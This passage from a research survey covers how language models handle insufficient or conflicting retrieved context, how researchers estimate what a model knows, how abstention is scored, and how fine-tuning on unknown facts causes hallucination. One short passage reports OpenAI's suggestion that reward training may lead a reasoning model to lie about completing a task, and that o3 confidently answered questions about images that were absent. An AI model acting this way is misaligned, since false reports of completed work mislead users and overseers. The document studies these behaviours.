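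A context can be relevant to a question without being sufficient to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), which summarizes a paper they co-wrote, gives the example of a question that says the "Page Not Found" error code, 404, comes from a room in a famous laboratory and asks which laboratory. A passage explaining what the error means and what causes it is relevant but insufficient, while one that names CERN is sufficient. Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

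Joren and colleagues found many insufficient contexts in standard tests. These made up 55.4% of the sample from Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, and 22.6% for FreshQA, which has questions about current information with hand-picked web pages.

Adding passages made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, while GPT-4o's changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, because a good passage lets a model answer more questions. The rise in wrong answers is a clearer sign of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

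These two figures probably cover different questions. In the charts by Joren and colleagues, the rate without context is for all the questions in a set, while the rate for insufficient context is only for questions whose passages were insufficient, and those may be harder. But difficulty cannot explain the whole increase. FreshQA had the smallest share of insufficient contexts, at 22.6%. Even if every error that Gemma made without context had fallen on those questions, its error rate on them would have been at most

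$$\frac{10.2}{22.6} \approx 45\%$$

The limit is even lower for the other sets. The passages must therefore have led Gemma to give wrong answers it would otherwise have avoided.

That result does not hold for every model. Mistral 7B answered 63.6% of the Musique questions wrongly without passages and 59.4% wrongly with them. On HotpotQA, another set that often requires combining facts, its error rate fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. The rates with passages include cases where the passages were sufficient, which helped it answer correctly. Mistral also declined only 7.6% of the HotpotQA questions without passages, and an insufficient passage does the most harm to a model that would otherwise have abstained.

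Most of these results rely on a language model to classify contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Joren and colleagues also had people label 115 difficult question-context pairs. The context was sufficient in 63 pairs and insufficient in 52. The table gives percentages within each group.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
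| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 52 contexts were insufficient, so one answer moves a score by about two points and small differences mean little. Claude's increase in wrong answers is much too large to dismiss for this reason. It was the most reliable model when the context was sufficient, but it gave wrong answers to more than a third of the questions when the context was insufficient.

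When Gemini 1.5 Pro only had to judge whether the context was sufficient, it agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, given detailed instructions and one example. But when it had to answer questions, it gave wrong answers to 40.4% of those with insufficient contexts. It could apparently recognise that information was missing when asked to check, but often did not use this ability when answering. This is encouraging for the kind of tuning that Li and colleagues propose, which could build on an ability the model already has. Llama 2's poor results with the tags suggest that smaller models may have less of this ability.

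Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the larger question sets, the strongest models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from knowledge the models already had, although some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the passage supplied part of the answer. One question was who originally voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. According to the context, this is a video game and Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, so the model only has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

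Joren and colleagues instead combined a judgement of whether the context was sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer, and had the model abstain when the combined score was too low. Among the questions a model did answer, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. A system can also look for better passages. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes one that breaks up a complex question and searches repeatedly for sufficient context before it answers.

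### Questions about a missing image

Sometimes the input that a question refers to is missing. OpenAI tested two 2025 models on this by removing all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

These answers are easier to judge than those in the other tests. A model that lacks a passage about Harry Potter may still know when the books came out, but general knowledge rarely helps with a question about one particular chart. Almost any specific answer is therefore made up, and is a hallucination even if the instructions allow outside knowledge.

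OpenAI suggests that training may be responsible. To earn rewards, a reasoning model may learn to lie about having completed a task or to be overconfident about an uncertain answer. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that developers' scoring methods encourage guessing. The behaviour changed a great deal between o3 and GPT-5, but comparing the two models doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

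### When memory competes with the passage

Models draw on memory even when they have a true and relevant passage. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) measured how much. They split 200 Wikipedia articles into atomic claims, then gave nine models between 2 and 50 claims about a topic with the request "With this information, tell me about [topic]". They also split each response into atomic claims and used an automatic tool to check which of them followed from the context.

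When the context contained 30 or more claims, an average of 67% of the claims in a response followed from it. Most models were close to this average, but for Phi-3, the weakest, only about half the claims came from the context, even with the longest contexts. When GPT-4o received four facts about the Boeing 717, it paraphrased them and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers. Tao and colleagues call such additions parametric knowledge, although the category also includes anything the model made up.

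They checked these additions against Wikipedia and found that accuracy rose as the context grew, levelling off at about ten claims. This does not contradict the finding that adding context can produce more wrong answers, because the requests were open-ended and a model could leave out any fact it lacked. The questions in *Sufficient Context* each require one particular fact, and if the passage does not contain it, the model has to supply it or abstain.

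When the request began "Using the provided context only", the models added very little from memory. But here the context and the models' memory largely agreed, so following the instruction did not require replacing a remembered answer. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied the harder case, in which the answer in a model's memory differs from the one in an accurate passage.

They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used questions from six existing datasets. To find out what the model remembered, they asked it each question several times without a passage and kept the most frequent answer if it made up at least half of the responses. Two other models then judged whether this answer conflicted with the passage, and they agreed that it did for 7,318 questions.

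Huang and colleagues then gave Llama the passages for these questions. Averaged over the six sets, its responses matched the passage 63.4% of the time and the remembered answer 10.9% of the time. About a quarter matched neither, so relying on memory was not the most common reason for departing from the passage. Some of the unmatched responses may have been correct answers in different words, since the scoring compares text.

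To find out where the remembered answers come from, Huang and colleagues looked at the model's feed-forward layers. A model of this type alternates between two kinds of component. Attention layers move information between the words in the prompt, including from the passage to the answer. Feed-forward layers process each word or word-piece separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of a model's factual knowledge. The output of a feed-forward layer is

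$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(x \cdot k_j)$$

where $x$ is the model's internal representation of the current word-piece. Each $k_j$ is a pattern to look for in $x$, and $v_j$ is what the layer adds to its output when it finds that pattern. The function $\sigma$ turns the strength of the match into an activation, $a_j$. Huang and colleagues count a unit as active if $a_j$ is above zero, and measure the activity of a layer by the share of its units that are active, averaged over the answer.

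They compared answers that conflicted with the passage to answers that did not. Most layers behaved similarly for both groups, but a narrow range of middle and later layers was more active for the conflicting answers. Suppressing these layers made the conflicting answers less probable.

Huang and colleagues conclude that overactive layers make the model ignore its context. But they obtained the model's answers by asking the questions without a passage, and the passages were accurate, so an answer that conflicted with its passage was generally wrong. The extra activity may therefore be a sign of incorrect recall as well as of ignoring the passage.

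The experiments on suppression provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues took the eight layers with the largest difference and multiplied their activations by a factor $\lambda = 0$, so that these layers added nothing. They also trained the model to prefer the passage, and tested each change separately. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Matches the passage (%) | Matches the remembered answer (%) |
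|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Selected layers suppressed, no training | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Selected layers suppressed, with training | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Eight random layers suppressed, with training | 67.7 | 7.2 |

Suppression alone worked nearly as well as training. In the trained model, also suppressing the selected layers reduced remembered answers by only 0.8 percentage points and hardly changed the use of the passage. Suppressing random layers made the model worse at using the passage and did not reduce remembered answers, so the selected layers do seem to have a particular role. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of suppressed layers to ten, the model became much worse at using the passage, so some of these layers must do more than store facts.

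In general question answering, where the model has no passage, suppressing the layers also lowered the probability it gave to the correct answer, because it could no longer make full use of its stored knowledge. A later section covers this trade-off for other kinds of training.

### Passages that contradict each other or the world

Retrieved passages may disagree, and a model that picks one answer without mentioning the other hides the disagreement from the user. Ming and colleagues made each of FaithEval's 1,500 inconsistent items by combining an original passage with a rewritten copy that supports a different answer. In one item, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in the first document and William Shakespeare in the second. They instructed the models to answer "conflict" if the context contained conflicting information or several answers.

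When given both the original passage and the rewritten one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported the conflict between them 94.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%, compared with 56.3% for Llama 3.1 70B, 14.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2.6% for the smallest Phi-3 model. The weaker models could read the passages but often failed to report the conflict. Command R, for example, answered 81% of the questions correctly from the original passage and 88% from the rewritten one, but reported the conflict only 44.3% of the time when it had both.

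When the answer was missing from the passage, the two strongest models reported this only about 60% of the time. They were much better at reporting contradictions, possibly because both conflicting answers are in the text, whereas a model must check the whole passage to establish that an answer is missing.

The instruction to look for conflicts also slightly lowered accuracy on passages that had none, from 90% to 85% for Claude and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

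The remaining 1,000 items, which contradict known facts, come from a set of multiple-choice science questions for schools. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a long passage with invented evidence for one of the wrong options. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, it wrote that wood is magnetic. Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly. With the false passages, it gave the answer that the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. People did so 95% of the time on a sample of these questions, so the passages were clear enough. Most models still had a large gap between the two scores when Ming and colleagues left out the passages, about 31% of the total, that did not contain the invented answer word for word.

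Llama 3 8B followed false passages even less often. Huang and colleagues also tested it on ConFiQA, a set of questions with deliberately false contexts. On the simplest part of that set, its responses matched the context 26.2% of the time and the answer it had learned in training 38.5% of the time. On the accurate passages described above, it had followed the context far more often than its memory. The difference probably reflects how strongly the model had learned the answers that the passages contradicted. The accurate passages corrected its errors, while the false ones contradicted facts it had likely seen many times in training.

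Models therefore favor memory over the context most strongly where memory is most likely to be right. FaithEval instructed the models to use only the context, so answering that wood floats because it is buoyant was still an error. But a search system may retrieve a false web page for a user who wants the truth, and a model trained to do well on these items would be more likely to repeat its false claims.

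## How to measure what a model knows and whether its answers stay within it

Researchers cannot read a list of known facts out of a model's weights, so to measure faithfulness to parametric knowledge, they estimate what the model knows, usually by questioning it, and then score its answers against that estimate. Any error in the estimate carries through to the score. For example, if they count a lucky guess as knowledge, a later "I don't know" to the same question will look like an over-refusal.

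The estimate is also hard to check because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out in their work on fine-tuning, there is no ground truth about what a model knows. Researchers can only judge a method indirectly, for instance by whether it predicts how the model will answer later.

### Asking the same question many times

Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), a method that sorts questions by how reliably a model answers them. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. Because a base model isn't trained to follow instructions, they put four solved examples before each question. The choice of examples can change the answer, so they repeated each question with ten different random sets.

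For each set, they collect one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word-piece, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks with some randomness. Each question therefore gets 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers. The temperature, $T$, controls the randomness and is 0 for greedy answers and 0.5 for sampled ones. $P_{\text{Correct}}(q, a; M, T)$, shortened to $P$ in the table, is the share of model $M$'s answers to question $q$ at temperature $T$ that match the reference answer $a$.

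| Category | Condition | Example question (reference answer) | Answers from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | $P = 1$ at $T = 0$ | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: always Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | $0 < P < 1$ at $T = 0$ | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | $P = 0$ at $T = 0$, but $P > 0$ at $T > 0$ | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
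| Unknown | $P = 0$ at both | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

Of a large set of questions generated from the database Wikidata, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. These categories predicted how often the model answered correctly after fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it on several sets of other questions, stopping each time its performance peaked. The resulting models correctly answered 95–99% of the HighlyKnown test questions, 53–70% of the MaybeKnown ones, 6.5–14.1% of the WeaklyKnown ones and less than 2% of the Unknown ones.

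The weak point is the boundary between WeaklyKnown and Unknown, because a single match in 160 sampled answers is enough to make a question known. "Journalist" is a common occupation, and a model that knew nothing about Scott McGrew could easily produce it after "film director", "actor" and "musician". Even a birthday is not safe from luck. A model that picked dates at random would hit the right one at least once in 160 tries with probability

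$$1 - \left(\tfrac{364}{365}\right)^{160} \approx 36\%$$

SliCK can mark a correct answer wrong because it requires an exact match with the reference answer. For the question about where Benedict is, the reference answer is "Hubbard County", so "Minnesota" would count as wrong even though the county is in that state.

Other researchers use different criteria for whether a model knows an answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 3 times in 10. SliCK would count the answer as known. So would *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), which trained models to admit ignorance and in its simplest method required only one correct answer in ten. Simhi and colleagues required six correct answers out of six because they wanted clear cases of knowledge. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), a similar training method, asked each question once, so the result would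 depend on which answer the model happened to give.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs no reference answers. They asked each question ten times and calculated the entropy of the answers,

$$u = -\sum_j p(a_j \mid q) \ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

where $p(a_j \mid q)$ is the frequency of answer $a_j$. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they spread out. They treated the half of the questions with the highest entropy as uncertain. This cut-off is arbitrary, since a model that knew nearly everything would still have half its questions marked uncertain. And a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has zero entropy, so the method would count the question as certain.

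Another approach is to ask only questions where it is clear in advance whether the model knows the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers published in 2023, which their Llama 2 models could not have known, and collected another 1,000 that the model had generated and could probably answer. This avoids most of the guesswork, but it leaves out facts the model has only partly learned, where deciding whether to abstain is hardest.

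### Testing a single claim

A longer answer contains many facts, most without a ready-made question to test them. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested which facts in a set of training answers the base model already knew. They split each answer into atomic claims and set aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. For every other claim, GPT-5-mini wrote five differently worded questions. The base model answered each question twice, without seeing the claim. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each answer implied that the claim was true, contradicted it or was unrelated to it.

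Let $e_j$ be the number of answers to question $j$ that entail the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The base model "consistently recalls" the claim, and so counts as knowing it, if

$$\left|\{j : e_j \geq 1\}\right| \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \left|\{j : d_j \geq 1\}\right| \leq 2$$

At least two of the five questions must get an entailing answer, and at most two may get a contradicting one. Becker and colleagues require at least two entailing answers because a single question might reveal its own answer. They allow some contradictions because a vague question may have several correct answers.

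Suppose the claim is that the lighthouse at Tarrow Point, an invented place, opened in 1874. The model might answer as follows.

| Question | First answer | Second answer | Question counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Tarrow Point lighthouse open? | 1874 | 1874 | Entailing |
| When did the lighthouse at Tarrow Point enter service? | 1874 | 1847 | Entailing and contradicting |
| Which building opened at Tarrow Point in 1874? | The lighthouse | The lighthouse | Entailing |
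| How old was the Tarrow Point lighthouse in 1900? | 26 years | 50 years | Entailing and contradicting |
| What is Tarrow Point known for? | Its beach | Its seabirds | Neither |

Four questions are entailing and two are contradicting, so the claim is known. If one answer to the last question had been "a lighthouse from 1890", a third question would have been contradicting and the claim would have been unknown, even though six of the ten answers would still have supported it. The test can also be lenient, since two entailing answers to different questions are enough to make a claim known if the other eight answers are unrelated.

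Both kinds of error matter in practice. One training answer claimed that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions asked for both the city and the year. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, gave the right year in nine of its ten answers, but for three questions one answer named the wrong city, so the claim failed with seven entailing answers. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with only four entailing answers, because the other six were unrelated to the claim and so didn't contradict it.

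Of the 8,199 claims that failed, 4.8% had at least six entailing answers. Another 19.2% had no contradicting answer. One of these was the claim that a large language model is trained to process and generate human language. The base model mostly answered "a language model", and GPT-5-mini labeled that answer unrelated because the word "large" was missing.

The thresholds affect the estimate even more than such mistakes do. Under the rule above, Qwen knew 79.4% of the claims that required stored knowledge. When Becker and colleagues required three entailing questions, each with both answers entailing, the share fell to 53.6%. When they instead ignored contradictions, it was 84.7%. None of these figures is the true one, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that treating knowledge as all or nothing leaves out partial knowledge and degrees of confidence.

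### Probabilities and internal states

Questioning a model reveals only what it happens to say. Another option is to look at the probabilities it gives to possible answers. The probability of an answer $a$ made up of word-pieces $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the word-pieces before $a_i$. This measures how likely the model is to produce that exact text, so a correct answer in unusual words gets a low score. A second measure, P(True), comes from showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and reading off the probability of "True". Researchers with access to the weights can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

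Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared these measures using a common definition of knowledge. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question and form every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge according to a scoring method $S$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q, a_{\text{correct}}) > S(q, a_{\text{incorrect}})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

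If $K = 1$, the model is counted as knowing the answer perfectly. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine also called B58. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct | $P(a \mid q)$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
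| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW". P(True) is high for both Volvo Buses and BMW Group, although they cannot both be right. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe found more knowledge than any of the probability measures in all three models tested. The average gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge. For 56% of the questions, none of 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. SliCK would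 almost certainly classify those questions as Unknown.

The experiment also shows that occasional correct answers can be misleading. The model gave at least one correct answer in 1,000 samples for about 44% of the questions, but its greedy answer was correct for only 21%. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy to 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the other correct samples were guesses.

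Probes also have weaknesses. The one in the table ranks Volvo Buses first but gives it a probability below 0.5 of being correct, so a system that answered only when the probability was above 0.5 would abstain. A perfect ranking is also more likely to occur by chance when there are few candidates. A random ordering of these six answers would put both correct ones on top one time in 15. A probe may also rank the correct answer first only because it gives low scores to the model's usual wrong answers. Ranking many candidates for the same question makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

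P(True) needs no training, but it did worse than SliCK in a small comparison by SliCK's developers. They set the threshold for P(True) so that both methods marked the same share of questions as unknown. After fine-tuning, the model correctly answered many more of the questions P(True) had marked as unknown than of those SliCK had marked. According to Becker and colleagues, probabilities for claims inside longer answers are even less reliable because they vary with the claim's wording and position in the text.

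Probes are more sensitive for finding out what information a model's weights contain, but repeated questioning is more relevant for judging whether the model abstains when it should. If a model would get a question wrong 1,000 times out of 1,000, declining to answer loses no correct answers, even if a probe can detect the answer in the model's activations.

### Scoring answers and abstentions

Once researchers have divided questions into known and unknown, they can count what the model does with each group. Li and colleagues use two accuracies. Accuracy on known questions, $A_k$, is the share answered correctly, and accuracy on unknown questions, $A_u$, is the share declined. They combine the two with the harmonic mean, which they call F1:

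$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_k A_u}{A_k + A_u}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either accuracy is low. On the ASQA test, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 81.6% and 2.8%. The ordinary average would be 42.2%, but its F1 is 5.4%. A model that never abstains and one that always abstains both score zero. (Li and colleagues list an F1 of 73.5% for the untuned Gemma 2 9B, but the two accuracies they give for it produce 79.7%.)

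Accuracy on known questions does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Before tuning, Llama 2 answered 8.5% of the known questions wrongly and declined to answer 12.2%. Swapping these two figures would leave its accuracy unchanged, even though the model would give more false answers.

Yang and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after training. A question counts as known if the original model answered it correctly, and their scores are:

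- Prudence: among the questions that the original model did not answer correctly and the trained model still does not, the share that the trained model declines.
- Over-conservativeness: among the questions that the original model answered correctly, the share that the trained model declines.
- Honesty: the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness.

The honesty score can be rewritten as

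$$\text{honesty} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{prudence} - \text{over-conservativeness}}{2}$$

which makes its meaning clearer. A model that never abstains scores 50%, as Yang and colleagues note. So does one that always abstains, and so, on average, does one that abstains at random without changing its other answers. To score above 50%, a model has to decline unknown questions more often than known ones. This is close to the evidence that the claim of Li and colleagues requires, namely that new abstentions fall mostly on questions the model could not answer.

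However, the score does not capture some of the damage that training can do. If the trained model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to answer correctly, neither prudence nor over-conservativeness gets worse. Yang and colleagues treat such losses as forgetting rather than dishonesty and report accuracy separately to catch them. They also use a single greedy answer to decide whether the model knows the answer to a question, so if the model guessed correctly by luck before training, a justified abstention afterwards can be counted as over-refusal.

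Zhang and colleagues use two other scores. The simpler one is accuracy on the questions a model is willing to answer, which a model can raise by answering only the easiest ones. The other is average precision, which requires a confidence value for every answer. In *R-Tuning*, the model first answers and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure. Its confidence combines the probability of its answer with the probability that it says it is sure. Researchers sort the answers from most to least confident, and let $P(k)$ be the share of correct answers among the first $k$. If $C$ answers are correct in total, average precision in its usual form is

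$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k \,:\, \text{answer } k \text{ is correct}} P(k)$$

Average precision is 100% if every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. A model that is equally confident about everything has an average precision close to its accuracy. An increase can therefore come from a better ranking, more correct answers or both.

For longer answers, the usual measure is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed for short biographies. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version that uses open models, divides the procedure into extracting atomic facts from a text and checking each one against a reference source. For a response $y$ with a set of atomic facts $A_y$ and a reference source $C$, which Min and colleagues took to be Wikipedia,

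$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The final score is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that the model answers. The definition gives every fact equal weight and assumes that the source does not contradict itself and that people would agree on whether it supports a fact. The score measures only precision, so a biography that states a single supported fact gets a perfect score, and abstaining on obscure people can raise the average.

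Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 individuals. ChatGPT's FActScore was 58.3%, excluding the 14.2% of requests it declined. Becker and colleagues count a refusal as fully supported when they compute FActScore. Under that rule ChatGPT's score would be 64.2%, and if refusals counted as zero it would be 50.0%. Becker and colleagues also leave out claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes, whereas Min and colleagues count a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia does not mention it.

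### One set of answers under different scores

The following invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Before tuning, a model answers questions 1–4 correctly and questions 5–8 wrongly. Three tuning methods, each applied to this model, produce models A, B and C. The figures in brackets are each model's confidence in its answers.

| Question | Before tuning | Model A | Model B | Model C |
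|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right (95%) | Right (80%) | Declines |
| 2 | Right | Right (90%) | Right (75%) | Declines |
| 3 | Right | Right (85%) | Right (70%) | Declines |
| 4 | Right | Right (80%) | Declines | Declines |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong (60%) | Declines | Declines |
| 6 | Wrong | Wrong (55%) | Declines | Declines |
| 7 | Wrong | Wrong (50%) | Declines | Declines |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong (45%) | Wrong (90%) | Declines |

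In the next table, each answer contains one atomic fact, and average precision covers only the answers that a model gives.

| Score (%) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known questions | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Accuracy on unknown questions | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Harmonic mean (F1) | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Prudence | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Over-conservativeness (lower is better) | 0 | 25 | 100 |
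| Honesty | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Average precision | 100 | 64 | Undefined |
| FActScore, refusals left out | 50 | 75 | Undefined |
| FActScore, refusals fully supported | 50 | 87.5 | 100 |

Model B is probably the best for most users, since it gives three correct answers and only one wrong one, but it leads on just three of the nine scores: F1, honesty and FActScore with refusals left out. Model A has the highest average precision, despite giving four wrong answers, because it is less confident in all of them than in its correct ones. Model B's only mistake is also its most confident answer, which brings its average precision down to

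$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) \approx 64\%$$

Average precision is still useful because it shows whether confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. A developer who made model A abstain whenever its confidence was below 70% would get a perfect result on these questions, but no threshold could do the same for model B. However, average precision measures what a model could achieve with such a threshold. Without one, model A would still give its user four false answers. This matters because Li and colleagues rely mainly on average precision to support the claim that tuning on insufficient contexts reduces hallucination in general question answering.

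Becker and colleagues count refusals as correct when they compute FActScore, so Model C, which never answers, gets a perfect score. The effect is large for real models too. In their test on biographies of 500 people, Alibaba's official Qwen 3 Instruct model refused 243 requests. Evidence supported 60.5% of the claims in the biographies it did write, but its FActScore was 79.3%. Becker and colleagues also report the number of refusals and of supported claims, so readers can see the inflation.

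### When the stored belief is false

All of these scores compare answers with the world or a reference text, and none directly measures faithfulness to parametric knowledge. When a model has stored something false, a correct answer contradicts that knowledge. For example, one of the training answers that Becker and colleagues tested correctly stated that dark matter is thought to make up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen 3 4B put the figure at 27% in all ten of its answers. The model had apparently confused dark matter's share of matter with its share of all mass and energy, which is 27%.

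The recall test correctly classified the 85% claim as unknown to the model. The false claim that dark matter makes up 27% of matter would have passed the test, because the base model repeats it consistently. SliCK would mark the question as Unknown if the model never gave the reference answer, so it would not distinguish a wrong answer that the model repeats from wrong answers that change each time.

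The same confusion affects the scores. If question 8 in the example were about dark matter, model B's answer of 27% would be false but faithful to its parametric knowledge. This answer would count as a failure, and the model would score higher by declining. If tuning had taught it to answer 85%, its factual accuracy would have improved, but the model would have gone beyond what the base model knew.

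Yang and colleagues distinguish honesty, stating what one believes, from truthfulness, stating what is true. They assume that when a widely used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a false belief. This is plausible for trivia, where most errors concern obscure facts, but less so for common misconceptions, which a model may have seen many times in training. They exclude questions about these from the assumption.

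Researchers could measure faithfulness more directly by applying the recall test to the claims a tuned model makes rather than to its training data. Whether or not a claim is true, it would count as faithful if the base model consistently recalls it and as going beyond the model's knowledge if not. The cost need not be prohibitive, since Becker and colleagues spent about $44 on GPT-5-mini to test and rewrite roughly 3,500 training answers, excluding the cost of running the base model.

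## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

The example answers used for supervised fine-tuning often contain facts the model did not learn in pre-training, because the people who wrote them could not tell which facts it had learned. Even when these facts are true, training on them can make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. These hallucinations are caused by the fine-tuning itself, rather than by a gap in pre-training or a misleading context.

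### The original experiment

Gekhman and colleagues devised SliCK to study this effect. They made training sets of equal size from questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is, and varied the share that SliCK marked as unknown. All the training answers were correct. After fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on each set, they tested it without a context on different questions about the same kinds of fact. The training sets did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a fall in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it had learned in pre-training.

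The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5–10 epochs (passes through the training set), when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training set gave almost the same peak accuracy, so they had done little harm by that point. By 50 epochs the model had learned every example, and the more unknown examples the training set contained, the lower the model's test accuracy was.

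Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a linear formula, which they fitted to results from all the training sets:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points and learning all the unknown ones subtracts about 4.2. In the actual experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs, a loss of 4.2 points.

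The damage was greatest when the model knew none of the facts in the training set. In that case, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions, the ones the base model knew best, fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Stopping early could avoid most of this loss, but Gekhman and colleagues point out that this is harder when a training set covers many tasks, each with a different best stopping point.

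### Learning the task without the facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models and looked for ways to prevent the damage. They trained the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown questions. The figures below are for this model unless stated otherwise.

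Accuracy on the held-out questions first rose to 93%, as the model learned to give short answers in the expected format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off afterwards. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on the known questions alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the fall, not fine-tuning itself. Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less firmly, dropping from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown questions.

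The model retained the known answers that were in the training set, with 99% accuracy on those questions at the end. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found a similar difference for biomedical terms. A model already knew the identifiers of 43 terms, and it forgot those left out of training faster than those included. Developers cannot protect everything a model knows by including it in training, because a training set can repeat only a small part of that knowledge.

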